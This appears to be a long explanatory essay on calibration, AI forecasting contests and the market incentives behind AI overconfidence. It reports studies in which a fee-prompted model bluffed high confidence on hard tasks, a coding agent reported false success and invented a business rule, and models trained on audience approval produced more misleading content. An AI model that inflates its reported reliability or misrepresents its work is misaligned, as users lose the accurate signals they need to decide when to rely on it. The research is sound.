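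Real forecasters rarely need anything so elaborate, because the weather isn't chosen to prove them wrong. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster who always says "30%" can expect 0.21 and the informed one 0.09. On the same questions, nobody can expect a better score than a person who knows the true probabilities and reports them, so the coin-tossing method fails against an informed rival.

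Adding more calibration checks does not solve the problem. A buyer might examine weekends separately, or days that follow rain, but *Any Inspection is Manipulable* explains that a forecaster who knows the list of checks in advance can pass them all. Testing two forecasters against each other works better. On the days when one says "30%" and the other says "80%", it cannot rain at both rates, so at least one must fail.

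Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, construct a calibration-based test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate, even when there is no rival forecaster. An ignorant forecaster can pass a test that is guaranteed never to fail an honest expert, so this one sometimes fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, although only in cases that are exceptional in a technical sense.

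Calibration can still be used to catch overconfidence. An adviser who says "90%" and is right 75% of the time has failed the test, even if it was easy to pass. But the theorem shows that buyers are wrong to treat good calibration as proof of expertise.

### AI forecasters in open competition

AI systems now compete under most of the conditions that favour accuracy, and they have improved quickly. In late 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, worse than the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically achieve on similar questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes frontier models as systematically overconfident on a set of 300 Kalshi questions, and mostly worse than a forecaster who just states the base rate.

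Systems built for forecasting do better. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of the contest in February, it projected that AI systems could pass the professionals by mid-2027.

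The average entrant is still far behind. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and humans took the top four individual places. A buyer who knows only that "AI" has caught up, and picks a system without checking its record, could get a much worse forecaster than they expect.

ForecastBench produces track records far faster than a human career does. A new system gets a provisional ranking once 225 of its questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

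Good Judgment has a commercial interest in disagreeing, but two of its objections are strong. First, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working mostly alone and rarely updating them, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round with human forecasters. Second, an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. A forecaster can copy prices without knowing anything about the subject and still be well calibrated and have a good Brier score, but a client could have read those prices for free.

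In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both humans and machines. Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to points, so entrants have less incentive to gamble than they would with a single prize. However, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions run for at most four months.

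Scoring helps developers improve their systems as well as rank them. Hindustan Times explains that developers can give an AI only the information available on some past date, have it forecast what happened next, and repeat this after every change to its instructions. Humans can't be retested this way because they can't forget the outcome. But later information can leak into the test and make the system look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) therefore cautions against trusting claims of parity that rest on past questions.

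Hedge funds, which lose money when they are wrong, are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts, a co-founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Investors in the start-ups may find accuracy harder to spot. Jeffrey Liang spent a couple of thousand dollars and less than 150 hours on the system that won the cup, and beat four companies that had raised over $15 million between them. One contest can't prove that his system is better, but it was also leading a second one.

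Spectacular profits are weaker evidence of skill than they look. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling his money about 16 times. If 65,000 people each staked everything on 16 coin tosses in a row, one of them would probably win all 16, and millions of Americans use these markets. His total profit therefore can't show whether he was skilled, though his individual trades could.

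A good score on short-range questions may not carry over to the questions that clients most want answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when asked what would happen under some condition, such as a change of policy. Nobody can check most such forecasts, because only one policy gets tried. To get around this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

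## What an AI system paid for being used reports about its own reliability

Forecasting contests score AI systems on accuracy, but companies that sell AI earn money from customers who use it. A system paid for being used has an incentive to sound reliable, much as human advisers overstate their confidence when they earn money for being hired. Language models are also overconfident without this incentive, and payment for use adds to that overconfidence.

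### Overconfidence with nothing to sell

When Michael and colleagues found that models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, their prompts offered no reward and asked for "an honest reflection" of the chance of being right. The 11 models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered trivia and science questions, law-school logic puzzles and reading comprehension questions. They also judged ready-made answers, about half of them false, which the prompt presented as their own. The results varied a great deal:

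| Model and task | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging ready-made answers | 96% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, logic puzzles | 86% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, logic puzzles | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-o3, true-or-false trivia | 83% | 86% |
| GPT-o3, reading comprehension | 76% | 98% |

Michael and colleagues also varied the difficulty without changing the subject, by having the models predict how long a person of a given age and sex would live and state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables gave the real probabilities. On average, the models put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was really 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 81%, when it was really 92%. Their confidence changed less than their accuracy as the questions got harder, which is the same hard-easy effect that people showed in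 Moore and Healy's quizzes.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, showed almost no overall overconfidence about lifespans (54% confidence, 54% accuracy), while ordinary chat models were overconfident (67% confidence, 53% accuracy). Some reasoning models may have drawn on memorized life tables, since over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of this.

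Some newer models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions and graded them by Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence can expect to score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, including one of Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't rank the models on calibration alone.

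Models seem to judge their own reliability less well on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested coding agents, models that write and run software by themselves. They succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model, and all of them overestimated their chances of success, both before starting and after finishing.

The feedback agents receive may be part of the reason. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in a company's business software got an error message whenever its code was faulty, but no feedback when it broke company policy or made a poor choice. It almost always reported success. In one case it made up a rule that damaged LED boards should go in the fridge and wrote working code that followed the rule.

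Better training can reduce this kind of overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to state a narrow range of confidence levels, which leaves later training few alternatives to reward. Teaching a model to use a wider range first, with targets based on its own repeated attempts at each question, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. But a model that can correctly judge its chances of being right may still report a different confidence level if doing so is rewarded more.

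### Paying an agent to take on tasks

Arghal and colleagues study this possibility with the Confidence Game, their model of an AI agent that earns fees. The example below uses simpler numbers than theirs.

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user. She can always do it herself, but the effort offsets 6 of that value, which leaves her with 4. The agent charges 2, and she owes the fee even if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating is worth 10*p* − 2 to her on average, so she should delegate when *p* is above 60%.

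Half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The agent knows which kind it has and reports either "high" or "low" confidence. Honest agents always tell the truth, while strategic agents say whatever earns the most fees. The user can't tell them apart, but she knows that half the agents are strategic.

If every agent were honest, she would delegate the easy tasks, gaining 7 from each, and do the hard ones herself, gaining 4 from each. She would average 5.5, which is 1.5 more than she could get without AI.

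In the second and last period of the game, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it always says "high". Out of every 100 tasks, the user hears "high" on all 50 easy ones and on the 25 hard ones that strategic agents have. A third of "high" reports are therefore false, but the agent succeeds after 70% of them overall, because (50 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.3)/75 = 0.7. Delegating the tasks reported as "high" is worth 5 on average, so the user should keep delegating them.

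This user isn't fooled, since she knows how often agents bluff. But her average has still fallen from 5.5 to 4.75, so she has lost half the benefit of having the agent. Being more sceptical wouldn't recover the loss, because she doesn't know which reports are bluffs, and rejecting them all would lower her average to 4.

If a larger share of agents were strategic, she would gain less, but she would keep delegating until every agent was strategic and she gained nothing. When fewer tasks are easy, she stops delegating at a lower share of strategic agents. If only 40% of tasks are easy, she stops once more than two-thirds of agents are strategic, and honest agents lose her business too.

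### Why agents do not stay honest

It might seem that agents would be honest in the first period to protect their reputations. Suppose they were, and the user knew it. When an agent said "high" and then failed, she would put the failure down to bad luck, because even easy tasks fail one time in ten. A bluff that failed would then do no damage to the agent's reputation, so any strategic agent with a hard task would do better to bluff. Honest reporting by everyone therefore cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour. (The proof leaves out equilibria in which both sides do worse in the last period than they need to.)

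Paying the agent only for successes would still reward bluffing. An agent that bluffed about a hard task would collect the fee 30% of the time, while one that told the truth would never collect it, so the agent should still bluff unless attempting the task has some downside for it. A penalty for failure could change this. If the agent earned 2 for a success and paid 1 for a failure, it would lose 0.1 on the average hard task and earn 1.7 on the average easy one. In Foster and Young's analysis, fines for fund managers drove away skilled managers along with the imitators, but an agent in this game knows before each task whether it will probably succeed, so it could turn down the hard tasks and still accept the easy ones.

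### When bluffing is the best response

How often a strategic agent should bluff in the first period depends on whether the user would still delegate to it after a failure. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, half the agents are strategic, and strategic agents always report "high". If an agent reports "high" and then fails, the user should believe there is an 89% chance that it is strategic. She would still delegate to it in the next period, so the agent loses nothing by bluffing and should bluff on every hard task.

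Now suppose only 40% of tasks are easy. The same failure raises the probability that the agent is strategic from 50% to 92%, which is more than two-thirds, so the user stops delegating. An agent that bluffs about a hard task now gets today's fee but has a 70% chance of losing the next one. It should bluff every time if it values today's fee at more than 70% of the next one, as an agent that values them equally does.

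A more patient agent does best by bluffing on about one hard task in ten. If it stopped completely, the user would go back to treating failures as bad luck, and bluffing would be safe again. Arghal and colleagues also describe a third case, in which the user loses trust whenever they delegate a task after a "high" report, even if the task succeeds. There, the agent does best by bluffing every time only if today's fee matters more to it than the next.

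In the full model, agents also differ in ability, which determines how often their tasks are easy. The user has to judge both ability and honesty from the same few events, and a single event can make an agent seem more able but less honest.

### When an agent claims too little confidence

The user learns how a task turns out only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep her from seeing it fail by persuading her not to delegate, which is one reason an agent might understate its confidence.

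An agent with an easy task, though, gains from saying "low" only if the user thinks "low" is at least as good a sign as "high". For that to happen, strategic agents would have to reverse the meaning of the reports by saying "low" about easy tasks and "high" about many hard ones. Honest agents use the words normally, so under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only when the user believes that honest agents are a minority, as Arghal and colleagues prove. They also prove that strategic agents who under-report on easy tasks bluff on some hard ones.

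Such a reversal seems unlikely in practice, because users would have to learn to take the reports to mean the opposite. The motive to avoid being tested is more familiar, since a forecaster can also protect a good record by answering only easy questions.

### What a model did when told to earn fees

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the simpler of two experiments, the tasks were hypothetical. The prompt gave the model its chance of success (85% for easy tasks, 15% for hard ones), what the user believed about its honesty and ability, and how much the current fee counted compared with the next. Since the prompt included the true chance of success, a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones.

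The prompt made bluffing an obvious choice by telling the model to maximise its total payoff from fees, calling it "strategic", and explaining that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The 56% therefore measures how the model plays a game in which it may bluff, and is weak evidence of how often it would mislead a user without such instructions.

Even with those instructions, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 situations where it should in theory have bluffed on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of those tasks. Its own estimates explain much of the difference. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a "high" report when she was certain to, and it expected to get less than half of the next fee in cases where its reputation was safe. When the payoffs it stated favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. It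 seems to have held back because it underestimated how much the user trusted it, not because it was reluctant to mislead her. A model that understood the user better might therefore bluff more.

How often the model bluffed also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions. The rate was lowest with the version used for the main results, which made the model estimate the payoff from each report before choosing. This suggests that small changes in instructions can make reports much more or less informative. Arghal and colleagues note that a provider could use this against users through instructions that users never see.

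### The same maths questions with and without fees

In the second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered each multiple-choice maths question twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once as an agent earning fees in the game. The table compares 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
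| Accuracy | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 87% | 74% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points, while its stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points, about as much as selling added to the confidence of Van Zant's human advisers. Arghal and colleagues could not find out why accuracy fell. They tried shortening the game prompt, allowing longer answers and removing the instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy was still lower than with the plain request. The game may have distracted the model from the maths.

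The model's confidence also became less informative in the game, which is stronger evidence that the incentive affected its reports. With a plain request, the model was much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In the game, this difference halved, and the model claimed complete certainty in 56% of its reports. A user who delegated only when the model was at least 90% confident would have seen the model's error rate double from 13% to 26%.

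The model also seemed to hide low confidence on particular questions. When it had reported confidence below 60% when simply asked, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of this could be ordinary variation, because a model asked the same question twice may solve it the second time or just give a different estimate.

### How much users lose

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain from honest agents. They base this on the bluffing rates from the first experiment and a simulated user, not on real users' losses.

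A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. In this version of the game, a task is worth 1, the user's own effort costs 0.5 and the fee is 0.1. Compared with doing the task herself, she gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. On average across the situations studied, half the tasks are easy and half the agents are strategic. If all agents were honest, she would therefore gain 0.125 per task. But a quarter of all tasks are hard ones held by strategic agents, who bluff on 56% of these in the first period and all of them in the second, an average of 78%. This reduces her gain by 0.25 × 0.78 × 0.45, or about 0.088 per task, which is 70% of the potential gain.

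The estimate depends heavily on assumptions that the experiments did not test. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's behaviour only in the first period and assumed it would always bluff in the second. The rough figure would fall from 70% to 50% if the model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks in both periods, or to 14% if only one agent in ten were strategic. Nobody knows what share of commercial AI systems behave strategically in this sense, so the 68% is best read as the result of one scenario.

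Arghal and colleagues also find that a user who knew how often agents bluffed, how many were strategic, and how many were able could avoid 29% of the loss by delegating more carefully. The other 71% would remain because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Warning users about overconfident AI would therefore recover less than a third of what they lose.

More capable agents do less damage by bluffing, mainly because they have fewer hard tasks to bluff about. If every agent were strategic and had low ability, with only one task in five being easy, a trusting user would lose 562% of the potential gain and would be much better off without AI. If every agent had high ability instead, with four tasks in five being easy, she would lose 36%. She breaks even when about 64% of agents have high ability.

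### From the game to a product

A commercial model doesn't collect the fees that its developer charges. The incentive in the Confidence Game can affect what the model says only if the developer puts it into the model's instructions or if training rewards reports that lead people to use the model more. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody needs to intend this, and they cite studies in which training on human feedback led models to manipulate and flatter users. If training can produce flattery this way, it could also produce inflated confidence, but their own experiments did not train a model.

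The experiments also tested only one model, and they simulated the user with a formula that updated beliefs perfectly. A human might be easier to mislead, or might abandon an agent after one bad failure when the formula would keep using it. A more realistic test would train one copy of a model on whether users were satisfied with the finished work and another on whether they delegated the task at all, then compare the chances of success that the two copies reported.

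If the incentive comes from instructions, a user can put the same question to a copy of the model without those instructions, as the researchers did with their plain request. This won't help if the incentive comes from training, because every copy of the model will have learned it.

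## Whether the market for AI systems resembles the market for experts

Relying on an AI system's answer and choosing which system to buy are separate decisions, and the market argument is about the choice of system. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ignore it and still renew the subscription, and a company can keep paying for a system its staff rarely trust. If confident answers persuade people but don't affect which systems they buy, overconfident systems will mislead users without driving out better-calibrated rivals.

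With human experts, the two decisions usually go together. A viewer who stops believing a pundit can change channels, and a client who loses faith in a fund manager can move the money. The table compares the two markets on the points where the analogy could fail.

| | Human experts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Audiences, clients, employers | Individual users, firms buying for their staff, evaluators who publish rankings |
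| What they choose | Usually a person or a firm | An answer, a model or a supplier |
| How soon errors appear | From a day (rain) to decades (fund managers) | From seconds (code that crashes) to never (a plausible but misleading summary) |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the client | The user, the employer or outsiders |
| How the supplier responds | Changes manner, or loses clients | Retrains the model or changes its instructions |

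A firm that buys AI for its staff is much like a pension sponsor hiring a fund manager. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe an employer who evaluates several systems and signs a contract with one supplier. The person who signs may never read the system's answers, and the employees who notice its mistakes may have no say over the contract. But the firm can run a proper trial before it signs, which a pundit's audience can't.

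How soon an AI system's errors become apparent depends more on the task than on the system. The same system may write code, which users can test, and give legal advice, which they can't test, so users may trust its legal advice because its code works. A rain forecaster can't gain trust this way, because she only forecasts rain.

AI systems can also harm people who never chose to use them. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organisations using the models may answer for it only if they are legally liable. Customers who aren't harmed by a system's errors have little reason to stop using it.

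### One model with millions of users

Selection for confidence could be faster among AI systems than among people because one system can serve many users. In the illustrative model of market selection, overconfident advisers took 46 rounds to increase their share of customers from 10% to 90%. A developer who removes the hedges from a popular AI system's answers changes what all its users hear at once, without any of them switching supplier.

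When many clients rely on one model, they are also more likely to be misled together. Suppose 1,000 clients each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The number of clients who get bad advice will almost always be between 160 and 240. If they all put the same question to a model with the same error rate and get the same answer, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 are misled. An error that affects so many people is more likely to attract a journalist's attention, but someone still has to recognise it as an error.

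Developers can also adjust a model's manner directly. Van Zant's human advisers kept exaggerating even when it cost them sales. A developer can compare two versions of a model, see which one people use more, and release that one. The released version may hedge less even if nobody intended to mislead users or noticed the difference. But the same control makes overconfidence easier to correct in a model than in people, since an employer can't retrain a thousand analysts overnight to be better calibrated. The developer's incentives therefore matter more, whether they favor overconfidence or calibration.

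Other features of AI help buyers, who can ask a model far more questions than a human adviser would tolerate. Michael and colleagues found a nine-point gap between models' confidence and their accuracy. By the formula used earlier for exposing an overconfident adviser, a gap of that size equals two standard errors after about 82 independent questions. An economist who makes three forecasts a year would need 27 years to answer that many, while a firm could test a model on 82 of its own past cases in an afternoon.

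A buyer can also ask the same question several times. If the model gives four different answers in the same assured tone, the buyer learns that its confidence was unjustified, which no single answer would have revealed. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the confidence is justified, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Finally, customers can check some outputs directly. A programmer who runs code doesn't need to know how confident the model was in it. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, though, as with the agent whose working code sent damaged LED boards to the fridge. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit has no comparable test. The market argument is therefore weakest for programming and strongest for one-off judgments, even when customers buy both from the same supplier.

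### What confident answers do to users

Users respond to how sure an AI system sounds. Koch (2026) reviews experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations whose style matched the model's own confidence. With these explanations, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy for all three models studied, and people were better at recognising which answers were right. Honest wording therefore benefits users, but this doesn't show that they would choose a product for it.

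Confidence seems to discourage people from checking AI answers too, as it did when people guessed weights. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which users were more likely to verify an answer themselves if it included a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Koch reports that in Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers, those who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, though the survey can't show which caused which.

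An AI system's confidence may even make its users more confident. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect without removing it. But the effect can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain.

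The wording of a hedge matters, as it does with human advisers. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but made users less willing to act on the model's answer. Impersonal hedges did not significantly affect this willingness. Neither kind changed how honest or competent people judged the system to be.

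In that last result, users relied less on hedged answers but did not think worse of the system that gave them. A developer might therefore lose nothing when its system hedges if customers choose products by their opinion of the system. But hedging could cost the developer money if customers choose by how often they act on the system's answers, or if the developer charges for each completed task.

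Some findings are more favourable to honest developers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites an experiment in which people were more satisfied and did better at the task when the AI expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it was overconfident. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that whether people accepted a model's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. Both findings suggest that users care about more than a confident tone, at least when they can see how well the system performs.

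Users may also overrate the results they get. Koch describes experiments in which people solved logic problems like those on the American law-school entrance test. Those who used a language model scored about three points better than a normal baseline, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. People who overestimate their results have less reason to look for a more accurate system.

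### Choosing a system instead of an answer

A trivia tournament comes closer to showing how people choose between rival products. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each round, every team picked two agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames, such as Magicarp, and had to judge them by watching them play.

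The teams mostly preferred the better agents. In the in-person tournament, the correlation between how highly teams rated an agent in their picks and how many points it scored was 0.76. Online it was 0.57, which could be due to chance because each tournament had only eight agents in the analysis. Teams also got better at choosing the right answer when their two agents disagreed, from 27% of the time at first to 75% later.

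High confidence did not protect an agent that made an obvious mistake. One agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. When teams revised an answer after seeing the agents' suggestions, they cited confidence scores as the reason only 2.2% of the time, and the decisions they made for that reason were right 52% of the time. Teams much more often followed agents that agreed with each other, and those decisions were always right.

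These players had nearly every advantage a buyer could want, since they got quick results, were penalized for errors and could see which agent was responsible. Even so, 73% of their decisions to mute an agent came later than ideal. The tournament is good evidence that people can choose AI systems by accuracy when they can see it. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the agents' confidence independently of their accuracy, so the results can't show whether players would have preferred the more confident of two equally accurate agents.

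*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the pressure on suppliers. The paper presents a winning entry in QANTA, a 2026 contest with a similar format. Das and Provath built two agents, one of which advised a human captain who could accept or reject its suggestions. During development, they noticed that wordy explanations and hedged answers made people less willing to use the agent's suggestions, so they restricted it to short answers with a numerical confidence estimate and a brief reason.

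Their other agent answered questions by itself, and a wrong answer lost half as much as a right one gained. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, answering gains *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one-third. Das and Provath nevertheless told the agent to answer only if it was at least 90% confident, because they had found its lower estimates unreliable. In the contest, it was right on 72.5% of the questions it answered, so its confidence estimates were unreliable even at 90% or above.

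The same two developers therefore reduced hedging where a person decided whether to accept the answer, and required more caution where mistakes were penalized on a scoreboard. Their observation about hedging is anecdotal, since they report no controlled comparison and the problem may have been wordiness. They also kept the confidence estimates, so they did not simply make the agent overconfident. But a developer who removed hedges to increase adoption would also remove a useful warning to users. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' answers were wrong 64% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40% when they didn't.

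Customers in a larger and less transparent market learned much less than the quiz players. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, based their experiment on the economic theory of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones (the lemons). In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time.

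Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The table shows how often a participant who delegated could expect to be right in each case. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right on their own about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing any system at random | Choosing at random among systems with a high label |
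|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Without labels, participants learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after each decision whether it was right. They delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. The labels had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. Participants with labels got 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

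Another group faced nine lemons but could identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated only 58% of their decisions to it and, as a result, got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to make a good system sound surer, because customers may otherwise underuse it.

Erlei and colleagues varied what people knew about the systems' accuracy, but not how confident the systems sounded. The available systems also changed after every decision, so none could build a reputation, and there were no real sellers who could respond. Neither this experiment nor the quiz contests followed paying customers over time, so none of them shows that market share changes with overconfidence. A developer could test this by randomly giving customers a calibrated or an overconfident version of the same model and comparing subscription renewal rates, but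 it might prefer not to publish the result if more customers renewed with the overconfident version.

### Benchmarks as track records

The labels in the lemons experiment represented benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks could supply the track record that pundits lack, because every system gets the same questions and the results are available before a customer has to choose.

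However, a benchmark that reports only accuracy can't reveal overconfidence. It would give the same score to the cautious and bold forecasters in the earlier example, because they make the same picks. It may also encourage overconfidence. If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", a model that is only 10% sure should still answer, since it gains a tenth of a point on average. Developers who compete for the top of such a ranking have no reason to train a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure.

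Benchmarks that collect stated confidence avoid this problem. *ConfidenceBench* grades models by their Brier scores, and QANTA published a separate measure of calibration. Overconfidence lowers a developer's score on such tests. But calibration on one benchmark may not carry over to another, because models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so a customer with hard questions needs an equally hard benchmark.

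Faulty tasks distort measures of calibration more than they distort rankings. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, so that right answers to them are graded as wrong. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time will score 72% and look overconfident by 18 percentage points. If all models lose a fifth of their correct answers, their ranking may not change. But a buyer will wrongly conclude that the model's confidence is unjustified, and a developer who trains the model to lower its confidence to 72% will make it underconfident.

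Suppliers can also choose which results to publish. In theory, this shouldn't matter if customers can verify quality and disclosure is free. The best supplier will publish its score, then the second best will publish to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down to the last. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice sellers often publish selectively or make bad news hard to find. They cite evidence that displaying restaurants' hygiene grades prominently improved hygiene and attracted diners to cleaner restaurants. They also cite evidence that public scores for health-care providers led some to select patients by risk. Similarly, a developer who trains a model for a particular benchmark might raise the model's score more than the quality of its work.

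A benchmark is therefore a better track record than most human advisers have, but it measures performance on different work from what the customer needs done. The lemons with high labels were right only 15% of the time in use because, in the experiment's story, their performance did not carry over from the test. A firm can reduce this risk by building a private test from its own past cases and recording each system's confidence along with its answers. Individual users rarely have enough cases with known answers to do the same.

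### A proof that competition can serve users

Collina and colleagues argue that competition between AI suppliers can protect users even if no supplier fully shares their interests. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI systems with ties to drug companies. Each supplier wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug. Because companies gain prescriptions at each other's expense, these biases cancel out if every relevant company has a system in the market, and the average of the suppliers' interests is the patients' recovery.

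Suppose there are two suppliers, and the doctor uses whichever system leads to the best results for her patients. With the systems now on offer, 60% of patients recover. A perfectly honest system would raise this to 80%. If either supplier offered the honest system, the doctor would choose it. One company would gain whatever drug sales the other lost, and both suppliers would value the extra recoveries, so at least one supplier would be better off. That supplier will offer the honest system, so the 60% outcome can't be an equilibrium.

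Collina and colleagues prove the general result that, in any equilibrium where the user picks the best single system, she does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one, minus a loss of at most 2*ε*. Here *ε* measures how far the best weighted average of the suppliers' interests is from her own. A suitable average only has to exist, so she doesn't have to work out the weights.

To test whether such an average is realistic, they created 100 AI "personas" by rewording the instructions to a model, and compared the personas' moral judgments with those of the original version. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single persona. When the task was to match real viewers' film ratings, the mix had over 70% less error. Using reworded instructions to one model is an easier test than using rival companies' systems, but the results were broadly similar for human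 answers to opinion polls and for the answers of nine different language models.

The theorem depends on two conditions that don't hold if the market argument is right. One is that the user knows how well each system will serve her, whereas the market argument starts from the premise that buyers can't tell. If the doctor judged the systems by how sure they sounded, a supplier offering the honest system might not win her business, and the proof would fail at that step.

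The other condition is that the suppliers' biases cancel out. A preference for one company's drug can offset a preference for another's, but all suppliers that charge for use benefit when people rely on AI more than they should, so averaging across suppliers doesn't remove that bias. Averaging doesn't fix shared overconfidence either. If one model's stated confidence is 95% and another's is 85% on claims that are true 60% of the time, any weighted average of the two is too high. Some newer models are underconfident, which makes it easier to find a mix that is about right, but the user would still need to know which ones.

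### Models trained to please an audience

El and Zou studied a market in which the audience could not check the facts. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

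Another AI model then looked for false or harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and events. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second version of the training.

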